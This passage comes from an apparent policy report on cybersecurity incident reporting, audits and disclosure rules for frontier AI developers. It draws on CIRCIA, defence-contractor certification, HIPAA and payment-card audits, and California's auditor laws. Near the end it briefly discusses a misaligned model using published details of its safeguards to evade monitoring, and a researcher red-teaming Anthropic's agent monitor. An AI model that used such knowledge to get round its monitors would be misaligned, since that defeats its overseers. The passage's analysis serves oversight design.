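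Few existing rules would qualify. The Securities and Exchange Commission's reporting period can start weeks after a company discovers an incident. Banks can report to their regulators by phone, without the technical details CISA wants. The Defense Department's rule looks more promising because it has the same 72-hour deadline, and 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors already report under it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). But Fein and colleagues note that CISA's proposal identified no rule that would qualify.

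The FRONTIER Act would probably fail the same test because its incident report has only a few short items, though its deadline fits. A developer would therefore have to report a weight theft to the federal government twice, unless the Under Secretary used the power to require more information. State AI reports couldn't substitute for CIRCIA reports, because the exception covers only reports to federal agencies.

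Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements. The 2023 Homeland Security report had recommended a common definition of an incident, common deadlines and a common form. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that companies file reports through a single entry point run by ENISA, which would pass each report to every authority entitled to it.

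A single portal for reporting cyber incidents would be easier to achieve than a single reporting rule, because existing requirements serve different purposes. CISA divides them into those that protect national security and public safety and those that protect consumers or investors. Reports of the first kind tend to be due sooner and go to a government agency, while reports of the second kind often go to the people affected. The details needed also differ. For example, the address of the hackers' server is no use to investors, who are more concerned with the share price than CISA is. But many of the basic facts are the same, and a company could enter those once.

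The TSA takes the simplest approach. It has its own legal power over pipelines, but its directives require operators to report to CISA, so it did not need its own portal. A future AI regulator could also have developers report ordinary break-ins to CISA, and keep a separate channel for breaches by a model, which CISA's rule mostly leaves out.

### CISA's standard form

On 9 November 2026 CISA introduced a new version of its general incident form. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), organisations use the form to report whether an incident involved malicious software, social engineering (tricking people), hacking techniques or an insider. They then describe what the attackers did, using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the non-profit MITRE. For now only civilian federal agencies have to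 report to CISA this way, but other organisations can use the form voluntarily. CISA has not said whether it will use the form for CIRCIA.

The shared vocabulary makes the reports comparable. Suppose three companies suffer the same attack. One writes that somebody logged in with a contractor's password, the second that an account was compromised, and the third that an intruder abused its remote-access service. An analyst searching the three reports for a common phrase would find none. With ATT&CK, all three can record the use of "Valid Accounts", the catalogue's name for logging in with real credentials. If the reports also list the same network address in the same week, the analyst has good reason to think that one group is behind all three attacks, and can warn other companies.

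The incident report proposed under CIRCIA would provide some of the numbers that the AI laws don't require. It would include the date an incident began and the date the organisation detected it, so CISA could calculate how long the intruder went unnoticed and compare that time across companies and years. The organisation would also have to describe the defences in place and say which of them helped to detect or limit the attack. California's four-item form for AI incidents doesn't collect enough information to calculate comparable figures.

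Participants in the June meetings objected that detailed forms would put descriptions of companies' systems, controls and unrepaired weaknesses in one place at CISA, where a single theft could expose them all. CISA said it was willing to hear how it could ask for less information. Detailed forms can also make reports look more precise than they are if companies choose different categories for the same event, or guess its starting date because they deleted their logs.

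An AI regulator could use most of CISA's fields unchanged, because most thefts from a developer would involve ordinary methods such as stolen passwords. If an agent breaks into another company, its developer could tick "hacking techniques", but that doesn't show whether the agent acted alone or on a criminal's instructions. The regulator would need to add fields for which model was involved, whether a person had instructed it to attack, which permissions it had, and how long it ran before somebody stopped it.

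## How reports are checked

CISA's standard form makes incident reports easier to compare, but officials still have to check whether the answers are true. A company may lie about its security, or it may be mistaken because a large network changes every day and managers often rely on year-old information. The best evidence on how well outsiders catch lies and mistakes comes from defence contracting, health care and card payments.

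### Five ways to check a claim

Suppose a developer reports that only 40 people can copy its model weights. Under self-attestation, a manager signs the statement and nobody else checks it. A document reviewer would read the access policy and the list of authorised staff, and might notice that the list has 55 names. An auditor on site would pull the permissions from the storage system and might find 300 accounts that can copy the weights. Scanning software would probe the network for known flaws, such as an unpatched server, but would reveal little about who has access. A government attack team would try to get the weights, perhaps by taking over the account of one of the 40 people.

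The costs below for document review and on-site audit are rough estimates. They assume that each assessor charges $2,000 a day, that the review takes two assessors one week, and that the audit takes five assessors four weeks. The cost of an attack test is the attacker's budget in RAND's security levels.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | Gaps the company knows about and admits | Gaps it hides or hasn't noticed | Staff time |
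| Document review | Missing policies; documents that contradict each other | Controls that exist only on paper | $20,000 |
| On-site audit | Controls that are absent or switched off on the machines inspected | Machines outside the sample; changes after the visit | $200,000 |
| Automated scanning | Known flaws on every system the scanner can reach | New flaws, insiders, isolated systems | Low enough to repeat daily |
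| Government attack test | Small weaknesses that together lead to the weights; whether anyone notices | Routes the team had no time or skill to try | Up to $1 million to imitate SL3 attackers, $10 million for SL4 |

A developer just above the states' $500 million revenue threshold could buy a review, an audit and a $1 million attack test every year for about 0.24% of its revenue. Cost is therefore a poor reason for a frontier developer to avoid outside checks, though it has been a much better one for small defence contractors.

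### What auditors found at defence contractors

Defence contractors with sensitive information on their networks had until the end of 2017 to meet the NIST security requirements on which the 110-point score is based. They attested to their own compliance by accepting a contract that contained the requirement. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) tested whether they had complied.

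The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 because their contracts had expired, they held no sensitive information, or they kept it on government networks. They examined the other nine, plus a tenth whose weaknesses they had reported the year before. Among the nine, they found weak passwords, unrepaired flaws, unprotected removable media, staff with more access than their duties required, and problems with multi-factor login.

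The sample wasn't random, so it can't provide a failure rate for all 12,075 contractors. The findings about the department itself are more general. Its contracting offices had no process for verifying a contractor's security before or after awarding a contract, and they didn't always know which contractors held sensitive information. An AI regulator could have the same trouble, because before an auditor can check how a developer protects its weights, someone has to list every place that holds a copy, including backups and rented servers.

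An audit also changes little if nobody acts on it. The inspector general recommended passwords of at least 15 characters, and the department's chief information officer refused, arguing that federal rules prohibited the stricter requirement. The auditors disagreed with his reading but couldn't overrule him.

### The certification scheme and its suspension

From 30 November 2020, the Department of Defense (DoD) made contracting officers verify that contractors had implemented the requirements. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) pointed out that this covered only new and extended contracts.

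The more ambitious response was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would require many contractors to pass an outside assessment before winning certain work. According to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026), the department introduced it in 2020. A redesign in 2021 cut its five levels to three and let more contractors assess themselves. The first phase, which requires only self-assessments, began in November 2025. The second was due to add outside assessments on 10 November 2026. The department, now rebranded the Department of War, suspended that phase on 13 July, so seven years after the audit it still relied mainly on contractors' own scores.

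According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, the department cited prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors as its reasons for the pause. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department cited estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two figures describe similar businesses, dropping the outside assessor saves only about 35%, and most of the money goes on work that a contractor has to do anyway for an honest self-assessment.

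Compliance can be cheaper in individual cases and still be a heavy burden. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* quotes the head of a five-person company who told a House hearing on 18 November that preparation, an outside assessor and any repairs would cost just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per employee. He wanted the department to mark sensitive information more precisely so that fewer companies would need to meet the standard, but he didn't want the standard lowered. A frontier developer has far more money, and its regulator can name the most important files in advance.

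Chief information officer Kirsten Davies defended the review by saying that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that an assessment shows only one moment. Both points are true, but they also apply to self-assessments, which nobody checks. Under the rules still in force, a contractor with sensitive information assesses itself every three years and affirms its compliance every year, according to DoD CIO's *About CMMC*. The department says it will also carry out "select government-led assessments". However, the department won't mandate new government assessments at the scheme's top level during the pause, according to a department memo cited in Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026).

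On 3 September the department told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from contracts. Its task force outlined short- and medium-term changes in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but outside assessments were still on hold as of the November hearing.

MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) describes a survey in which 78% of contractors said they were continuing towards certification or already had it. This may overstate the share, since Redspin, which ran the survey, employs CMMC assessors, and contractors that had given up were probably less likely to answer. But only about 11% of subcontractors said the larger companies they work for had paused the requirement, so customers may keep part of the scheme in force.

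### The price of a false score

While the scheme stalled, the Justice Department pursued false scores through the False Claims Act, under which anyone who knowingly bills the government on false grounds can owe three times the loss. LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021. Government assessors examined its systems in February 2024 and gave it −170. It had failed requirements worth 280 of the 313 points that can be deducted, or about 89%.

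Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) states that the two scores were less than four months apart, although the dates it gives are 28 months apart. Some controls could have lapsed in that time, but the government alleged that LOGZONE had known of its failures since May 2021, before it submitted the perfect score.

LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144. It had received $682,193 under the contracts, so it kept about $175,000 before its own costs. If an honest self-assessment costs the estimated $388,600, a contractor facing the same settlement would save money on average by lying unless it had more than a 77% chance of getting caught. This very rough test of deterrence leaves out legal fees and lost business, which could matter more than the settlement.

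Other cases have cost more. In March 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million. Crowell & Moring (2025) call this the first such settlement over a contractor's failure to update its score promptly. MORSECORP had reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was −142, but it waited almost a year to correct the record. In November 2026 ILC Dover and a related company settled for $13 million. The government alleged missing controls and inaccurate assessments over more than six years, but did not allege a breach (Legal 500, *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors*, 2026).

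That makes the False Claims Act stronger in one respect than the incident reports required by state AI laws, because the government can act before anything is stolen or anyone is hurt. But the Act protects only government money. A developer that lied about security to win a federal contract could be liable, but the government would need another law to pursue the same lie in a published safety framework. It might use the Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive business practices. *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024), from the Commerce Department agency NTIA, describes how the commission has sued companies that broke public promises about security and, in many cases, made them accept outside audits.

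### Health-care audits with few investigators

HIPAA, the 1996 federal law on health records, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to protect patients' data. The Office for Civil Rights, which enforces it, audited 166 health-care organisations and 41 contractors in 2016 and 2017. Auditors used documents uploaded by each organisation to rate it from 1 to 5 on each requirement.

The office's *2016–2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) described widespread non-compliance. Only 14% of the health-care providers and insurers audited for security, and 17% of the contractors, had substantially met their duty to analyse the risks to electronic records. This is one of the law's most basic requirements, because an organisation needs to know where its records are before it can sensibly choose how to protect them.

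The audits were also narrow. The health department's inspector general reported in 2024 that they had tested only eight of HIPAA's 180 requirements. Two of the eight concerned security, and both covered administrative safeguards, not physical or technical ones. A hospital could therefore have passed with unencrypted laptops and an unlocked server room.

Several hundred thousand organisations fall under HIPAA, and each had a tiny chance of being audited. The office's investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while reports of breaches affecting at least 500 people rose from about 200 a year to more than 700. Each investigator therefore had about five times as many large breaches to handle. An office in that position will tend to investigate breaches after they happen and put off checking whether organisations could have prevented them, though the fall in staff doesn't prove that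 audits got worse.

### Testing the card scanners

Companies that accept payment cards must follow a security standard written by an industry council. Many online shops must have an approved vendor scan their websites for flaws every three months. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested these vendors by having them scan a test shop with known flaws.

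The researchers built an online shop called BuggyCart with 35 security flaws they could switch on or off, so they knew what a correct scan should find. They then had six scanning services test it. None fully followed the council's scanning guidelines, and the services issued certificates to shops that still had major vulnerabilities.

The researchers then wrote their own lightweight scanner and ran it on 1,203 real shopping websites. About 86% of them (some 1,035) had at least one violation that should have made them fail. This evidence is a little weaker than the result from the planted flaws, because an outside scan can't show how a site's owner obtained its certificate and some violations matter more than others.

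Price and convenience may partly explain the failure. The shop chooses and pays the vendor, and most shops want a certificate at the lowest price. A vendor that denies more certificates therefore risks losing customers to a more lenient one.

### What a useful audit needs

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat directly tested the effect of an auditor's pay. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose some plants for a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). They assigned each of these plants an auditor, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less.

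Measuring smoke is simpler than judging the security of a computing cluster, so the size of the effect may be different for AI developers, but the same remedy applies. A regulator could collect a fee from each developer, assign the assessors, and re-examine a sample of their work.

Even an honest audit may not work as a check if the client can withhold the result. MORSECORP's consultant gave the company an accurate but unwelcome score, which the government didn't receive for almost a year. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors would prevent this by sending their findings to the government and the company at the same time.

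Auditors also need access to the right evidence. The HIPAA auditors saw only documents, so they could find a missing risk analysis but not an unlocked door. For an AI developer, useful access would include the live permissions on the weights, the logs of AI agents' actions, and unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes. An auditor given the redacted version of Anthropic's August risk report would know that six of the ten controls had caveats, but couldn't test any of them.

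Competent auditors will be harder to find. NTIA notes that organisations already certify cybersecurity auditors and that some have begun to certify people for AI work. But a certificate is weaker evidence of competence than a test, as the card scanners showed. NIST could build a small mock cluster with dummy weights and planted flaws, and a regulator could license only the teams that find most of the flaws.

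Staffing needs overwhelmed the health office but should be manageable here. If five assessors visited each of 15 developers for four weeks a year, the visits would take 1,500 working days, or about seven full-time people. But those seven people could earn much more at the companies they inspect, and an assessor who hopes for a job there next year has a reason to be lenient.

### California's auditor laws

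California has started to regulate AI auditors but does not require frontier developers to have their safety frameworks audited. On 9 September 2026 the governor signed AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 creates a public registry, and from 1 January 2029 anyone must register before carrying out a "covered AI audit" in the state. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes such an audit as an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

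An audit of whether a large developer follows its SB 53 framework would cover security controls, at least indirectly, because the framework includes the developer's promises about protecting unreleased weights.

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes the rules on auditor independence. An auditor can't take a job if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it can't review its own earlier work. It also can't assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit while at the developer in the previous 12 months. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would help a regulator recheck an old audit after a theft.

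These rules restrict moves in one direction, from developer to auditor, by stopping a developer's recent security chief from auditing the same systems. They do less about fees, because a registry lists who may audit but doesn't assign auditors to companies. A developer would presumably still choose and pay its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations" that meet the state's criteria. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, although an audit can help limit a developer's liability for harm. Illinois' audit requirement, which starts in 2028, will probably create more work for auditors than either of these laws does. An audit done only to satisfy Illinois law might not count as a covered audit in California, so the auditor might not have to register there.

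OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards for AI audits are still developing. This concern is reasonable. A registered auditor can describe its procedure by citing published standards, but Mitch and colleagues found that several of the most important controls for protecting weights have no detailed standard.

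On 18 September the governor issued an executive order that brought forward some of the deadlines by about a year. If the registry's deadline is one of them, the registry would open at about the time Illinois' audits begin. The order also raises the possibility of placing state-recognised verifiers on site at frontier developers, which would go much further than either law.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

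The idea of putting outsiders inside the companies had come six days earlier from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that frontier developers admit embedded third-party evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

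An evaluator who works inside a company for months could notice things that an annual visitor would miss, such as engineers routinely switching off a control before a deadline. But it isn't clear that the job includes checking security controls, since someone could evaluate what a model can do and how it behaves without seeing who can copy the weights. The access also depends on the companies' pledges, and they can narrow it or end the arrangement. California's order is the most concrete public step towards making such access a matter for government, but the state is still only considering the idea.

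On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the companies' executives as favoring self-regulation over government oversight.

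"Internal controls" could easily include controls on access to model weights, but the phrase could also mean a process for approving new models. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor who found that a company had ignored it could not cite a penalty. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". If that job includes overseeing the accord, Clayton could use his access to intelligence about foreign hackers to help auditors decide what to look for.

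### What insiders can report

Employees may know things that an auditor isn't shown, such as that the security team learned the audit date in advance or that managers kept a worse assessment quiet. The MORSECORP case began with an insider, according to Whistleblower Law Collaborative (2025), the law firm that represented that person. Greenberg Traurig traces another case, against the biotechnology company Illumina, to a whistle-blower's complaint. Illumina paid $9.8 million in July 2025.

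The False Claims Act encourages this by letting a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, usually between 15% and 30%. For MORSECORP's $4.6 million, that would be $690,000 to $1.38 million. In a smaller case, the Department of Justice reported that Jaime Gomez, a former quality-control manager at the machining company Swiss Automation, would receive $65,291, about 15.5% of the company's $421,234 settlement.

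SB 53 protects whistle-blowers but doesn't reward them. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. But an engineer whose job didn't involve the risk of critical safety incidents might have to rely on weaker general laws if they reported unprotected weights. In the EU, rules that ban retaliation against whistle-blowers have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

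California's protection under SB 53 might not have covered Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote a memo to OpenAI's board about theft by foreign governments. If the law had been in force when OpenAI dismissed him, he would first have had to show that managing such risks was part of his job as a technical program manager. He would then have had to argue that weak defences against spies were a specific and substantial danger, even though nobody had stolen any weights.

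Insiders can't replace auditors, because they see only their own part of a company and some will be mistaken or have a grudge. Lawsuits are also slow. MORSECORP learned its real score in July 2022 and settled in March 2025. During a delay that long, a thief could use a stolen model for more than two years. An insider's warning about model weights needs to reach somebody who can inspect the systems within days. Mitch and colleagues include protected whistle-blowing in SAFE-AI, the strictest of their four options, which would also give the regulator its own inspectors and attack testers.

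## Who may read the reports

Security reports and audit findings can go to the public, regulators, other developers and investors. These readers need different amounts of detail, and details that are useful to them may also help a thief.

### What each reader can do

Although members of the public can't inspect a developer's network or order a repair, they can switch to another company's product, write to their representatives, or embarrass the developer into improving its security. To do these things, they need a few figures they can compare between companies, and they rarely need to know how a particular security control works.

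A regulator can ask follow-up questions, send inspectors and seek fines, so it can use far more detail. It needs to know which controls failed, on which systems, and what the company plans to do about the failures.

Other developers mostly need technical facts, such as the flaw an intruder used or the address of the intruder's server. They need these facts within hours, because the same group may attack them next. They don't need the victim's name, and because they are competitors, they shouldn't learn how the victim trains its models.

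Investors want to know what an incident will cost. They need little technical detail, but they all need the news at the same time, since anyone who hears it early can trade on it.

### How much a report helps an attacker

Companies often object that a detailed report does an attacker's research for free. How far this is true depends on what the report contains.

An unpatched flaw is the clearest case. If a developer reports on Monday that its remote-login server has a serious flaw that engineers will fix on Friday, an attacker who reads the report has four days to exploit the flaw. Once it is fixed, that information is almost useless to an attacker.

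A list of controls gives attackers less immediate help but stays useful to them for years. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cryptographic system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A rule that two people must approve each copy of the weights roughly meets this standard, since a thief who knows the rule still has to deceive or bribe two people. A honeypot doesn't, because it works only while intruders can't tell which file is the decoy. A developer could therefore publish the two-person rule in full and keep the honeypot's location secret.

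A score can help a thief choose a target, though it doesn't reveal how to break in. If two developers have equally capable models, one at SL2 and the other at SL3, a criminal group will try the SL2 company first. An incident count helps a thief least, because a high count could reflect either weak defences or good monitoring, and an outsider can't tell which.

### Where delay, aggregation and redaction fail

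Most of these risks shrink if a company publishes later, combines its figures with others, or blacks out the sensitive parts. Delay works well for anything the company can repair quickly. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. But some weaknesses take years to fix. Anthropic has acknowledged that it doesn't aim to stop the most capable state attackers, and waiting 90 days to publish that would not have changed it. Delay also leaves other companies with the same flaw exposed for longer.

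Aggregation hides each developer's figures only if the group is large. If a regulator publishes an average of 30 incidents for two developers, the one that had 10 can work out that the other had 50. Even among 15 developers, readers could easily match an anonymous description of a major breach to a news story. California's yearly summaries, which leave out company names, will have this problem.

A company can redact a report to hide a precise weak point or an embarrassment, and a public reader can't tell which. Someone else has to see the full text and judge whether the company had a good reason for the redaction.

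AI models may also read the reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, could use details of its safeguards to evade them. An agent with internet access could read its developer's public report. Redacting that report wouldn't help if the agent could find the full version on the company's network.

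### Legal protection for candid reports

A company may write a vague report because it fears that a precise one will end up in a newspaper, a lawsuit or an enforcement case. CIRCIA, the federal reporting law for critical infrastructure, addresses all three fears in the U.S. Code section *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*. The section exempts reports to CISA from federal, state and local public-records laws. Nobody can sue a company for submitting a required report, and courts can't admit the report as evidence. CISA must conceal the victim's identity when it passes information on to the public or to infrastructure owners.

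The law also bars federal, state and local governments from regulating a company on the basis of information they got "solely" through its report to CISA. This protection is narrower than immunity, because a regulator that learns about the same incident from a customer or a news story can still act, and courts can still obtain the company's logs and ordinary emails.

The limit on using reports in enforcement does not apply to a regulator that lets companies meet its own reporting duty by filing with CISA. The Transportation Security Administration's pipeline directives allow this, so the agency could presumably use those reports in enforcement. A developer that wanted to file one report for all agencies might therefore have to give up some of its protection.

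Until CIRCIA's rule takes effect, companies can still report voluntarily. Mascellino notes that the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program can keep these reports from the public. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information*, a company must include an express statement requesting this protection, so it could lose the protection through a clerical mistake.

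The state AI laws protect the secrecy of reports but do not appear to place a comparable limit on their use in enforcement. California exempts both incident reports and the quarterly summaries of internal risk from public-records requests. Its Office of Emergency Services can still share them with the governor, the legislature, federal officials or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. In Illinois, incident reports go straight to the Attorney General, who can seek fines, so a developer's lawyers will consider the risk of enforcement before they approve a report's wording.

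California lets a developer redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years. New York's amended law has much the same clause. But California doesn't require the developer to send the state an unredacted framework, so a bad redaction may go unchallenged unless somebody investigates. The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by requiring an unredacted copy for the Under Secretary.

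In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They may request only what they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Under the Code of Practice, signatories publish summaries of their safety documents when needed to address systemic risks, but may leave out anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive business information. EU rules on access to documents are a little less protective than the American exemptions, because the public interest can outweigh a company's commercial interests.

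### Sharing between developers

Developers can also warn each other directly, as OpenAI did through the Frontier Model Forum after the campaign to extract its models' reasoning. However, competitors that exchange information risk accusations of collusion under antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of this risk. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the law protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the federal government. The law's text in the U.S. Code also bars governments from using what companies share under it to regulate those companies' lawful activities.

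The law was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through short extensions, with gaps between them. One extension expired on 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, but the president did not sign the next until 3 February. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that companies would struggle to make long-term plans around such short extensions.

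The latest extension of the cyber sharing law runs to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, and 35 business associations want the final version to keep that provision. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has refused to allow a long renewal unless it also forbids officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senators were still negotiating over the defence and funding bills on 3 December, according to Richman (2026) in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*.

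The practical damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. That matters for AI developers, who are still building their sharing arrangements. He also said the law's definitions would benefit from an update to cover threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another company's outputs. A developer that warned a rival about such an attack today would probably, but not certainly, have some legal protection.

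### The intrusion into CISA's chemical-security system

Hackers can break into the government systems that store reports, even when the reports are legally protected. In January 2024, intruders got into CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, through which high-risk chemical plants had been required to submit detailed security information under an anti-terrorism programme.

The intruder got in through an Ivanti device that provided remote access. CISA had issued an emergency directive on 19 January telling federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in such devices, and it says it quickly complied. The intrusion still took place, between 23 and 26 January. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the intruder installed a web shell, a program that accepts commands over the internet, and used it several times over two days. CISA then took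 the system offline.

The system held several kinds of record that a saboteur would want:

- surveys of which chemicals each plant held, how much, and how it stored them
- assessments of each plant's vulnerabilities, including the location of its security features
- security plans describing fences, locks, alarms and cyber controls
- personal details of 506,191 people whom the government had vetted for links to terrorism

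CISA had encrypted the data and found no evidence that the intruder copied any of this or got beyond the Ivanti device. But the Department of Homeland Security told Congress, in a notice that Senator Charles Grassley (2025) attached to a letter to the agency, that because the system was old and kept limited records, CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". Investigators also found copies of the encryption keys stored in the same environment, although CISA reported that the intruder could not have seen them. The evidence therefore establishes that an intruder controlled a device at the system's edge for two days, but not that anyone stole the plants' security plans.

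The department told Congress that much of the plants' information might be available from public sources. A plant's address may well be public, but an assessment of its weak points probably isn't.

Some of the exposure was avoidable. Dark Reading's *Threat Actor May Have Accessed Sensitive Info on CISA Chemical App* notes that the programme had expired in July 2023, so CISA still held the data six months after its authority to collect it ended. Disclosure was also slow. The department notified Congress on 29 March, and officials confirmed the breach to reporters from March, but TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* describes the June notices to plants as the first official disclosure.

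CIRCIA requires CISA to protect reports to at least the "moderate" federal standard, which is for systems whose compromise would cause serious harm. A store of frontier developers' security reports probably belongs under the "high" standard, which is for systems whose compromise would cause severe or catastrophic harm. CISA's collection will also grow, because the law requires other federal agencies to forward any cyber incident report to it within 24 hours.

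Deleting old reports limits the damage from a leak. If 15 developers each file a report every quarter, a regulator that keeps them for ten years will have 600, while one that deletes them after a year will have 60. Officials could read the most sensitive parts on the developer's premises and take away only their own conclusions.

### Trading before a breach becomes public

Secrecy creates a different problem if the developer is publicly traded. In *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches* (2019), Joshua Mitts and Eric Talley looked for signs that some investors knew about breaches before companies announced them. They studied put options, which give the holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price and gain value when the share price falls. An option to sell at $90 might cost $1 when the share trades at $100. If news of a breach pushes the share down to $80, the option is worth at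 least $10.

Mitts and Talley compared companies that were about to announce a breach with similar companies that weren't. Before the announcements, put options on the first group had unusually high trading volume and unusually many contracts outstanding. This is consistent with some traders having early notice, but it doesn't identify them. They could have been hackers, employees, or outsiders who had noticed that a company's security was poor.

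At least one insider has traded on a breach before it was made public. The credit bureau Equifax discovered a huge breach in late July 2017 and announced it on 7 September. Jun Ying, a senior technology executive at the company, sold his shares in August and avoided a loss of more than $117,000. He later went to prison for four months.

With a confidential report, more people learn about an incident before it is public, including officials, assessors and lawyers, and a long delay gives them more time to trade the company's shares on that knowledge. This risk doesn't justify publishing while intruders are still in the network, but a reporting law should ban everyone who sees an unpublished report from trading the shares and set a date by which the incident must be made public.

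### What to disclose about models used internally

Charnock and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to decide what developers should disclose about the models they use internally. Their work covers models that do privileged tasks inside a company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining infrastructure, even if customers can use the same models.

They propose 15 example disclosures in four categories and discuss the risks of each category:

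- **Capabilities**, such as test scores and the share of internal computing that these models use. This could reveal a developer's strategy, and rivals might speed up their own work in response.
- **Usage**, such as which tasks the models do and how long they run without human direction. This could expose valuable working methods or attract criticism.
- **Safety mitigations**, such as monitoring systems and the results of attempts to fool them. This carries the greatest security risk, because it could show attackers how to get past the safeguards.
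- **Governance**, such as who has access and which uses the company prohibits. A company that must publish unflattering findings may stop looking for them.

They mainly propose that companies publish a high-level summary and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders through secure channels. Some details could go to regulators first and to the public after a short delay. They also say that a company can usually describe how it trains a model to behave without creating a security risk, but often can't safely describe the specific safeguards meant to catch violations.

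They pick out four priorities for companies that won't disclose everything: the worrying behaviours a company monitors and its planned response, how far its internal models exceed its public ones, the safeguards in place, and the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews. Readers could compare that share across companies if every company counted changes the same way. They also suggest an update every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

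Giving details to a trusted outsider can improve security directly. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which he could hardly have done from a public summary.

They are less convincing when they argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a published report leaves a written record, but the defence contractor LOGZONE reported an inflated score despite leaving such a record. They accept that outsiders may be unable to verify a report. They also leave the exact division between public and confidential information to future work, so for now the companies decide it.

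### A public summary and a confidential annex

A regulator could make that division itself by specifying which details go in each layer. The table sorts ten sample fields, most based on the candidate measures for AI developers described earlier.

| Field | Public summary | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | A range, such as under 50 accounts or 50 to 500 | Exact numbers for staff, software and AI agents |
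| Phishing-resistant login | Share of all accounts | Share of accounts that can reach the weights, and every exception |
| Limit on outgoing data | Whether an assessor has tested it | The rate, the routes it covers and the test results |
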